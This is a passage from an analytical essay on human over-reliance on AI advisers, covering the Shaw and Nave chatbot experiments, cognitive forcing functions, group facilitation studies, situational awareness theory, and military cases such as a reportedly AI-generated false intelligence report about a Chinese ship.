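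Offloading is harder to recognise when doing the delegated subtask involves making the decision. Suppose an intelligence analyst has a model translate an intercepted order, then spends an hour working out what the enemy unit will do. One word in the order can mean "withdraw" or "redeploy", and the model translates it as "withdraw". This counts as offloading by definition, because she delegated only the translation and did the reasoning herself, but the translation had already settled the main question.

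People can also surrender their judgement to a model while appearing to work hard. An officer might spend half an hour raising objections to a plan the model recommended, then accept the plan because the model has an answer to each one. Thinking of objections is part of deliberation, but he has checked nothing outside the chat. If the model has the wrong location for a bridge, all its answers may rest on that mistake.

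Justified deference is accepting an adviser's answer in place of your own reasoning because there is good evidence that the adviser is more reliable. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange examines the main argument for such deference, that mixing your own reasons with those of a more reliable adviser will only make you less accurate.

That is true for a doctor who can't tell when the adviser is wrong, but often she can tell, because she knows something the adviser doesn't. Lange therefore argues that people should treat an AI system's answer as a strong reason to believe it, without discarding their own reasons. He says a user should defer to a reliable system unless the question lies outside the area where testers have validated it, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system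 plausibly did not consider.

Justified deference is hardest to identify when it looks just like surrender. A doctor alone with a convulsing child takes a drug dose from a model that her hospital has tested on children's doses, and she doesn't recalculate it. Her deference is justified if she would have stopped on noticing that the child weighed less than any in the tests, or had a liver disease she hadn't mentioned to the model. A doctor who would have given the drug regardless has surrendered, even if the dose is correct. The two doctors differ only in what they would have done in other circumstances, so observing one correct decision isn't enough to tell them apart.

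Lange's fourth circumstance is also easy to abuse. Someone who dislikes a recommendation can nearly always think of a factor the system may not have accounted for, so algorithm aversion could look like careful judgement.

### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments in which participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

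In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to work alone and gave the other 238 a chatbot running GPT-4o, which they could consult as much as they liked or ignore. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

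| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **No chatbot** | 45.8% |
| **Chatbot set to be right** | 71.0% |
| **Chatbot set to be wrong** | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave summarise this as a 25-point gain in accuracy when the chatbot was right and a 15-point loss when it was wrong, although the loss in the table is 14.3 points. Wharton Executive Education describes these figures as the effect of consulting the chatbot, but they also cover the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened it. If the chatbot had no effect on those questions, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right (25.2 / 0.544) and lowered it by about 27 points when it was wrong (14.3 / 0.528). Participants who opened the chatbot followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

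Participants rated their overall confidence once, after the last question. Average confidence was 77.0 per cent among those with the chatbot and 65.3 per cent among those without. Some of the increase was warranted, because access to the chatbot also raised accuracy across both kinds of question combined, from about 46 to 51 per cent. But overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from about 20 points to 26. Participants were not detectably less confident when the chatbot got more questions wrong.

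The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, of whom 228 had 30 seconds per question and the rest had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot for six questions and answered one without it. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent without the chatbot and from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent with it. People under the limit did not consult the chatbot more often (49.9 per cent of questions, against 53.9 per cent without a limit) or follow its wrong advice more often (72.3 per cent, against 74.6 per cent).

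Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender (following wrong advice) relative to successful rejection (rejecting it and answering correctly), with an odds ratio of 3.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). This was mostly because successful rejection fell by about 12 percentage points. Surrender rose by only about 4 points, and the share of people who rejected the advice but still answered wrongly rose by about 8. The researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some people in this last group may not have finished.

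Under time pressure, a chatbot was very useful when its answers were correct. People who consulted it on at least two questions answered 71.3 per cent correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The other 212 got neither incentives nor feedback.

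| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No incentives or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Incentives and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People given financial incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. But they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the feedback.

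This time participants rated their confidence after each question. Their confidence averaged 82.2 per cent with the chatbot and 77.5 per cent without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

The pooled data, which include a small online replication of the first experiment, cover 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. People were more likely to be misled if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking.

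### Whether the participants surrendered

The argument from these results to a worrying kind of surrender has four premises:

1. A wrong chatbot made people less accurate than they would have been alone.
2. It did so because they adopted its answers.
3. They adopted those answers with little or no checking.
4. They should have checked.

Random assignment supports the claim that a chatbot giving wrong answers lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell because people adopted those answers, but the rate at which they followed wrong advice overstates its influence, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, which many people would have given anyway. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot were wrong 54 per cent of the time, while those who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer 80 per cent of the time.

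The claim that people didn't check is much weaker, because Shaw and Nave inferred it from the answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7 per cent, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which Shaw and Nave counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, people rejected the advice and were still wrong.

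This classification fits the paper's definitions poorly. A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation but missed the flaw counts as having surrendered, while one who copied a right answer without reading the question isn't counted. Rejecting the advice and solving the problem alone is classed as offloading, even though the person has delegated nothing.

In the third experiment, participants given incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often as those without them. This is the best evidence that people skipped checks they could have made. However, the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, which the others had no easy way to learn.

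Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps to distinguish surrender from deference based on the chatbot's apparent accuracy, because feedback should weaken that deference. But a few errors may not outweigh a long record of good answers. Suppose a participant has used chatbots for ten similar problems and got nine right answers. She consults the study's chatbot four times and learns that it was wrong twice. In her experience, chatbots have now been right 11 times out of 14, or 79 per cent, which is better than the 64.2 per cent that people with incentives and feedback scored on their own. If she can't check an answer, following it is still her best option.

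In this experiment she could have checked, since testing whether the ball costs 10 cents takes a few seconds. A check is worth making when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

If a participant thinks the chatbot is wrong one time in ten and that a check would catch half of its errors, checking earns her an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 cents = 1 cent, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. Participants without incentives had even less reason to check. The same calculation would nearly always favour checking for an official deciding whether to evacuate a town, so the official would have much less excuse for accepting the advice unchecked. The official might also be less inclined to do so, but the experiments don't show whether that is true.

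Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational and may be optimal when the system is statistically better than the person. Nave makes a stronger claim in the Wharton article, that people adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The closest evidence for this is the rise in confidence, but people may also feel more confident because they know the answer came from ChatGPT.

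### When following the adviser pays

If q is the share of advice that is wrong, and the gain of 25 points and loss of 15 stay constant, access to the chatbot changes average accuracy by:

25 × (1 − q) − 15 × q = 25 − 40q percentage points

People do worse with the advice than they would alone only if more than 62.5 per cent of it is wrong (q > 0.625), or about 64 per cent using the unrounded figures. If the adviser is wrong 5 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by 23 points, even if people accept its answers as uncritically as Shaw and Nave fear.

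The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that an error caused by wrong advice does k times as much harm as an error prevented by right advice. The harm caused and the harm prevented are equal when 25 × (1 − q) = 15 × k × q, which gives:

q = 25 / (25 + 15k)

If k is 5, the adviser then does more harm than good once over 25 per cent of its advice is wrong. This threshold falls to 14 per cent if k is 10 and about 3 per cent if k is 50. In a river town, right advice might mostly spare people needless evacuations, while wrong advice leaves them at home when the levee breaks. If k is 50 there, an adviser that is wrong 5 per cent of the time does more harm than good, despite the 23-point rise in accuracy. If instead right advice prevents the disasters and wrong advice causes only needless evacuations, k might be 0.2, and the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

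The gain and loss also depend on who is taking the advice. In the third experiment, people without incentives or feedback gained 26.1 points when the chatbot was right and lost 11.7 when it was wrong. If all errors count equally, the chatbot would help them on average until about 69 per cent of its answers were wrong. People with incentives and feedback gained 16.8 points and lost 18.7, so their threshold was only about 47 per cent. They resisted wrong advice better, but they also did much better without the chatbot, so they had less to gain and more to lose. These thresholds are rough because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot.

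Professionals probably resemble the people with incentives and feedback more closely. The physicians who consulted CORA about skin conditions gained 16 points when it was right and lost 18 when it was wrong. These figures also give a threshold of about 47 per cent, the error rate above which the advice would do more harm than good on average.

### Observing how people reason

To tell justified deference from surrender, researchers need evidence of what people did before they decided. Software can record which documents they opened and for how long, though this doesn't prove that they read them. A doctor who reads the whole patient file before consulting a model may open nothing afterwards, so the recording has to start before the advice arrives.

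Researchers can ask people to list their options before they see the advice, then check whether the final choice was on the list and whether the person went back to any of the other options. The request may itself make people think harder, so researchers should ask only a random half of the participants to make a list and compare the two halves' decisions.

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. An experienced doctor can recognise a rash in two seconds, while an officer can question a chatbot for half an hour without ever checking its map. A more informative measure is whether people slow down when they have reason to doubt the advice, such as when a case falls outside the range on which the adviser was tested.

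In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. This can reveal whether they compare alternatives or just reread the recommendation. But talking may change how they think, and researchers have to transcribe and analyse every session, so samples tend to be small.

Chat logs are cheaper and don't interrupt anyone. They can separate a user who asks only for the answer from one who asks what would make it wrong, but they miss any reasoning that happens outside the chat. Researchers also have to sort the messages into categories, which requires judgement. Two coders usually sort the same messages independently, and Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

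kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,655 messages between group members by purpose, such as asking for information or agreeing on a choice. They measured agreement between coders on 22 per cent of the transcripts using kappa, which corrects for chance. If two coders agree on 90 per cent of messages but would agree on 80 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.5. The study's kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.79, which is good enough to compare groups but leaves some doubt about individual messages.

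Researchers can also ask people for their reasons after the decision. Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to the advice to give shorter justifications, but a language-model adviser supplies a justification that anyone can repeat at length. It is better to ask something the advice didn't answer, such as what fact would have changed the person's mind.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Combining them with a planted reason for doubt would test deliberation more directly. For example, some of the coordinators deciding about the east bank could find a note in the file saying that the model had never been tested on landslides. If coordinators are deferring for good reasons, those who see the note should open more evidence, take longer or reject the advice more often than those who don't. If the note changes none of these, the coordinators have probably surrendered.

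### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can proceed. It might require them to give their own answer before they see the advice, or to explain why the advice could be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts on 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant produced a plan and a draft from long material, such as a set of product reviews. Before judging whether the draft was ready to use, one group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, and another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

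The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question may have been ineffective or harmful. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a developer who chose between the two kinds by asking users would probably pick the less effective one. In a separate think-aloud study, 12 people tried both kinds.

An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, similarly found that the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people considered most frustrating or complex. Officers and doctors who dislike a prompt may learn to click through it. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing functions worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

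Forced reflection may also fail because the person has nothing to check the advice against. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Predicting whether a patient will become violent is hard even after long thought. The paper also cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball question takes less effort than solving it, but this usually isn't true of judgements about an enemy's intentions.

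Even a prompt that works adds time to every decision, including those where the advice was right. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and a one-minute prompt increases the number of errors people catch from one to three. The prompt takes 100 minutes in total, or 50 minutes for each additional error caught. A staff planning an evacuation over several days can easily spare that time, but an air-defence crew may not have an extra minute for each decision.

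### Whether a shared adviser narrows a staff's options

Military staffs and medical teams usually deliberate in groups, and part of a group's value is that its members think of different things. Suppose there are ten workable plans and each of five officers independently thinks of three at random. The chance that all five miss a given plan is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so together they bring an average of 8.3 different plans to the meeting. They bring only three if they all take the same three plans from the same adviser.

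Real officers share training and habits, so their plans would overlap more than this even without an adviser. The adviser's three plans may also be better than most of the others. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that language models' product ideas were better on average than people's, but less varied. A staff could therefore get better plans on average and still miss an unusual plan that the enemy doesn't expect.

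Earlier studies cited in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas also become more alike when they work with language models. But *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) notes that little is known about whether help from these models erodes the benefits of a diverse group. Product ideas and stories also differ greatly from courses of action that have to fit the terrain, the available forces and the law.

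An adviser can affect a discussion even after people stop using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), people answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either empathic or formal. Participants later used similar language in face-to-face interviews with another person. In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant, which affected the words they shared, what they paid attention to and how they understood the task. Such effects appeared even when people reported little trust in the AI.

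These effects could make a staff better or worse. People who share terms and a picture of the situation coordinate more easily. But if an adviser calls an event "the flood", a staff that adopts the word may be slower to discuss a landslide. Riedl and colleagues measured alignment between people, not the number of options they considered.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study in which a model managed the discussion without recommending an answer. Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member had some information the others lacked, so the group had to pool it to identify the best candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, a GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the candidates'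 ratings or the right choice.

All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without the facilitator and 56.5 per cent of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups with the shared facilitator also disclosed more private facts about the best candidate than unassisted groups (2.3 on average, against 1.7). Groups with private facilitators disclosed 1.9 on average, a difference from unassisted groups that could be due to chance.

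Some of the improvement may have come from groups with a facilitator being more likely to agree. Their odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times those of unassisted groups. If the published odds ratios are accurate, unanimous votes for a wrong candidate also became more common, unless about two-thirds of the unassisted groups were already unanimous. A staff that agrees on a wrong plan may be worse off than one that is still arguing.

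*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active members, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the groups' choices.

The facilitators may explain the different results. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds, while GPT-5 stepped in only when it rated an intervention as likely to help. But the groups also started with different kinds of information. Córdova and colleagues gave each member information that favoured a different candidate, so the members had reason to argue. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city.

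If all the members of a staff consult the same adviser before a meeting, they may arrive favouring the same plan for the same reasons. A sycophantic adviser could instead leave each officer more attached to a different plan. Consulting several models might help if their errors differ. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one on two of three tasks (73.7 against 70.6 per cent on a task about income), but five advisers were not significantly better than one. The study measured individual accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether more advisers would widen a group's discussion. Researchers could test this in a wargame by counting the distinct plans that officers write down before they consult an adviser, and then how many of those plans the staff discusses.

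## Situational awareness: whether the decision maker knows what is going on

A military staff can compare ten plans carefully and still choose a bad one because everyone is wrong about which bridge the enemy holds. Careful reasoning corrects such a mistake only if it leads someone to check the evidence. When a language-model adviser supplies most of the information about the situation, the decision makers may not have seen that evidence themselves.

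### Perception, comprehension and projection

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard definition of situational awareness in 1995. She divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

For the coordinator in the river town, perception would mean knowing that the dam has stopped releasing water, the river is falling and two residents have phoned about cracks in the ground. Comprehension would mean realising that the slope above the east bank is starting to slide. Projection would mean expecting the slide to cross the hill road, perhaps while the buses are on it.

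People can fail at one level and not at another. A coordinator who took both calls but blamed the cracks on dry weather would know the facts but misunderstand them. Another might understand that the slope was moving but expect it to hold until noon. The higher levels mostly build on the lower ones but also influence them. For example, somebody who expects a flood will look at river gauges and not at hillsides.

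The relevant facts depend on the job. The bus drivers need to know the state of the road, and the hospital staff need to know how many injured people to expect. An officer could therefore know a lot about a battle and still lack awareness of the part she has to make decisions about.

### Knowing what the adviser knows

People who take advice also need to know which sources it draws on, what it leaves out and how certain it is. This is separate from knowing the situation itself. An officer may know exactly which reports her chatbot searched and have no idea whether a bridge is still standing. Anyone who has just walked across the bridge knows that it is, even without knowing anything about the chatbot's sources.

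In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), an assistant built on OpenAI models advised people guarding a simulated industrial site. It once wrongly stated that the main entrance was on the north side, where there was a body of water. The assistant had only a general description of the site, so a user who knew that would have had good reason to doubt anything it said about where things were.

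The other error was harder to guard against. The developers had told the assistant that it had one unit of each type, yet when somebody asked whether more armed units were available, it answered yes. A user who knew that the assistant's instructions covered the number of units would have had more reason to trust this answer. To catch the error, the user would have had to know the number of armed units independently.

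Model answers often do little to help readers understand what is going on. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model answers to questions such as whether an approaching object was a ship. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 2.43 for showing their sources, assumptions or reasoning, compared with between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for proposing clear actions. The raters agreed poorly, particularly about how well an answer supported understanding and showed its grounds, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The raters were also judging how a decision maker would probably read the text, and nobody tested what a decision maker understood from it.

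### Watching a machine and reading a summary

Automation can leave people unaware of a situation they are supposed to be supervising. A pilot who flies by hand notices each change because she has to respond to it. With an autopilot on, she may go an hour without having to respond, so she looks at the instruments less often and thinks less about what they mean. Researchers call this being out of the loop.

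Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues explain in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* that automated systems can fail abruptly in conditions they were not designed for, leaving an operator to correct a situation she has stopped following. Drawing on Endsley's work, they add that more capable automation can make this harder, because people have to step in less often and so are less aware of what is happening.

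Reading a summary could also reduce people's awareness, but for a different reason. The analyst who reads one page instead of two hundred reports may be active and attentive, but she no longer sees the evidence itself, whereas the pilot can still check the altimeter at any time.

Summarising also reverses the order of Endsley's levels. A model needs some interpretation of the situation to decide which facts to include, so the reader sees facts already filtered through that interpretation. For example, a summary organised around a flood has no obvious place for two calls about cracks.

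An analyst who reads the original reports also notices details such as how many come from one informant, which ones contradict each other and which unit has stopped reporting. A one-page summary would leave out most of these details. They are useful for projection, because a person who knows what is normal is more likely to notice when something has changed.

The two problems need different remedies. Sometimes flying by hand should help the pilot, while the analyst would have to read some of the original reports.

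### How a summary can improve awareness

Without a summary, people seldom read all the evidence. Suppose an analyst has one hour, which is enough to read 20 of 200 reports, only one of which contains the fact that matters. If she picks 20 at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If a model reads all 200 and includes the fact in its summary 60 per cent of the time, she is six times as likely to learn it. The summary improves her chance whenever the model is more likely to include the fact than she is to find it on her own.

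She could also split the hour between the summary and ten originals. That raises her chance of learning the fact only from 60 to 62 per cent, since the ten reports probably don't contain it. But they are a good check on the summary. If it misrepresents one report in five, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of her ten is misrepresented, and she may notice the mismatch.

These sums assume that the model omits facts roughly at random. The model is probably more likely to omit a fact that doesn't fit the question, and that may be the fact she most needs. If she had several days, she could read all 200 reports, and the summary would lose its advantage.

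German soldiers who analysed the Khan Shaykhun attack with a language-model tool scored higher, which is some evidence for the benefit. However, they had the tool open while they answered, so their scores reflect what they could find in half an hour rather than what they knew.

### A commander who can ask anything

A hypothetical commander takes over a sector at midnight knowing only its boundaries and her orders. Her adviser has every report and answers any question correctly within five seconds. It is not obvious whether she knows the situation.

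There is a good case that a decision maker who can quickly look up what she needs knows what is going on, or nearly does. No commander keeps everything in her head. A pilot who reads his altitude off an instrument when he needs it is aware of his altitude, and nobody would think better of him for memorising it. If the decision maker can always get a correct answer within five seconds, learning it in advance may seem a waste of effort.

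However, she has to think of the question. People ask about what they already suspect, and the coordinator in the river town had no reason to ask about hillsides. A general question such as "What could kill people here tonight?" partly solves this problem, and every commander should probably ask it. But she then depends on the adviser's judgement of what is relevant. A complete answer might also list fifty dangers, and she would need to understand the sector to know which to pursue.

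A five-second delay can also matter, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.25 kilometres while she waits for one answer and 12.5 kilometres while she waits for ten. Real advisers are sometimes wrong, and she can't recognise a wrong answer about the number of armed units unless she already has some idea of how many there are.

One way to settle the case is to imagine that an important fact changes and nobody tells the commander. Suppose the enemy crosses the river at one o'clock. If she finds out before she commits her reserve, she has a way of keeping track of the situation, even if she holds little of it in memory. If she would give the right answer only after somebody told her to ask about the river, she had access to the fact but was not aware of it. By this test she is unaware at midnight, though she might be well informed after fifteen minutes of good questions.

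People may not ask an assistant many questions. In the trial by Price and colleagues, participants typed an average of only about one specific question per simulated run, probably partly because the task was simple. Still, access to an assistant that can answer questions is poor evidence that people have asked any.

### One person's awareness or a whole system's

Endsley treats awareness as something in individual minds, so a team has good awareness when each member knows what their own job requires. In 2006, Neville Stanton, a British human factors researcher, and his colleagues proposed that awareness is instead distributed across a system of people and equipment. Each part holds different information, and the system works when the right information reaches the right part at the right time, without anyone having to know all of it.

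The distributed account fits the way military staffs work. A logistics officer and an intelligence officer see different things on the same map, and making each learn everything the other knows would be pointless. The account also draws attention to communication between people, where much information gets lost.

Endsley objected in 2015 that a map or database holds information without understanding it, so awareness still has to be in somebody's head. The disagreement is largely about whether holding information counts as being aware of it. A language model complicates this argument because it also combines reports into a statement of what they mean. People may then act on that statement even though nobody has understood the evidence behind it.

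In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter. No language model was reported to have played a role, but the accident shows what each account can explain. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the carrier strike group's first sign of trouble came when its legal officer noticed friendly markings on a contact previously misidentified as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the cruiser's captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

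On Endsley's account, the captain did not know what he was shooting at, while on Stanton's, information about the aircraft failed to reach the person with the authority to fire. Both descriptions are useful, but the first might lead the Navy to train captains or change their displays, and the second to change who speaks to whom when a contact looks wrong.

The accounts disagree more sharply about the commander who knows little. If her staff and adviser track everything and warn her in time, the system's awareness is good on Stanton's account, but her own is poor on Endsley's. Her poor awareness may be acceptable for routine supply decisions, where other people can correct a mistake the next day. It is much less acceptable when she alone can order an irreversible strike, because her approval is then supposed to be a check on the system, and she can't provide that check if she knows only the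 system's conclusion.

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

A failure of this kind may have brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

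Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a detailed summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had provided on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation.

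The account rests on four anonymous sources. Only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Many outlets carried the story, but their articles repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it.

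If the account is right, the false claim passed through the following steps.

| Handover | What the recipient got | What went wrong or remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Pacific command to chatbot, through the analyst** | Intelligence on the ship's manifest | The chatbot misidentified the cargo. |
| **Chatbot to analyst** | A false conclusion about the cargo | The analyst passed it on. Whether the analyst compared it with the manifest is unknown. |
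| **Analyst to the wider military** | A report in the standard format | The report looked like any other, although a chatbot had supplied its conclusion. |
| **Report to commanders** | A claim that the ship carried nuclear components | Commanders treated the claim as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. |
| **Report to the officials who re-examined it** | The same claim | They found the error. What made them look is unknown. |

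The chatbot's error is hard to assign to one of Endsley's levels because CNN could not determine what the cargo was. The chatbot may have got an item on the manifest wrong, which would be an error of perception, or it may have identified the item correctly and misjudged its purpose. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which are used both in ordinary industry and in enriching uranium. A reader told that the cargo was "vacuum pumps" could have asked an engineer what they were for, but a reader told only that it was "components of a nuclear weapons programme" would not have known to ask.

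Whichever error the chatbot made, the commanders received its conclusion as a plain fact about the ship. They had no apparent reason to ask what the fact meant, because the interpretation was already in the report. An error of comprehension becomes much harder to see when the next reader perceives an earlier reader's interpretation as a fact.

The commanders' projection was also wrong, since they were preparing to stop a delivery of nuclear components that did not exist. Their reasoning may still have been sound, and they may have had a good idea of how China would react to a boarding, since that would have depended very little on the cargo. One unnamed source said that the report "almost started a war", but this is one person's estimate of what would have followed.

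The clearest failure was in awareness of where the advice came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that officials determined on closer examination that AI had supplied the report's contents, which implies that most readers had not known. They therefore couldn't ask what the chatbot's answer was based on or how certain it was. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because the standard format made a chatbot's answer look like the work of a trained analyst. Somebody might have opened the manifest if the same sentence had appeared in a chat window.

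Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. This could be true of the analyst, although Keating acknowledges that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI. It fits the commanders poorly, because if they didn't know that a machine had produced the claim, they were trusting the intelligence system as they normally would. In that case, training them to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped unless somebody had also labelled the claim as AI-generated.

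Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

Stanton's account explains this incident better than Endsley's in one respect. The analyst and the commanders all believed the same thing, so comparing their individual beliefs would have shown excellent agreement. Tracing the claim from person to person shows that the manifest was available in Hawaii but its contents never reached the people planning the boarding. People can also distort a claim in retelling it without any AI. TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, for example, called the supposed components "nuclear arms" in its headline.

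The late check can be read as a success for the wider system, since nobody boarded the ship, but counting on such a check would be unwise. One of CNN's sources said the incident was not isolated, and officials said the US military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before operational use, according to Ynet.

### The school in Minab

A missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, is another case in which a fact did not reach commanders, but AI's role in the strike is disputed. The strike took place on the first day of the war, in late February 2026. Keating puts the dead at more than 150, mostly children, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

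The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval site. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System to process targets at the time, with Anthropic's Claude reportedly embedded in it. Keating says the system's role in this strike is an open question and outdated data was the likely cause. Neither account establishes that a language model recommended the school or that its advice misled anyone. A commander working entirely from the old database could have made the same mistake. A language model with access to both databases might have brought up the 2019 note, but one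 that searched only the target database would have repeated the error.

### A trial with drone pilots

Experiments can test awareness under conditions that we can't reconstruct from the reporting on these incidents. Dulchinos and colleagues, most of them at NASA, had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. Each pilot flew two 15-minute scenarios with a chat-based assistant and two without it. In one type of scenario, a drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in the other, the weather worsened for all four drones.

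The assistant reported changes in a risk score and recommended responses, such as returning a drone to base. Pilots could type "why" to get a reason. The researchers scripted its messages and do not describe it as using a language model, so the trial is stronger evidence about advice given by chat than about freely generated prose.

After each scenario, pilots rated their own situational awareness on a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 46. The average was 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But all ten pilots responded to both the battery fault and the weather when they had the assistant, while without it only two responded to the fault and five to the weather.

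Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in objective performance, but the battery result looks too large to dismiss. Eight pilots responded only when they had the assistant, and none responded only without it. If the assistant made no difference, an eight-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance less than once in 100 such trials.

The ratings probably didn't capture this because people can't report being unaware of something they haven't noticed. A pilot who never saw the battery draining had no reason to rate her awareness lower. Dulchinos and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough. The sample was also very small, and individual scores ranged from 15 to 41, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference even in how aware pilots believed they were.

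They also suggest that the assistant had opposite effects that cancelled out. Pilots who rely on an assistant to track risks may pay less attention to battery levels and visibility, but they also learn from its alerts about dangers they would have missed. The trial can't separate these effects. Including a fault that the assistant failed to report would have helped show whether pilots who had come to rely on the assistant were slower to notice the fault.

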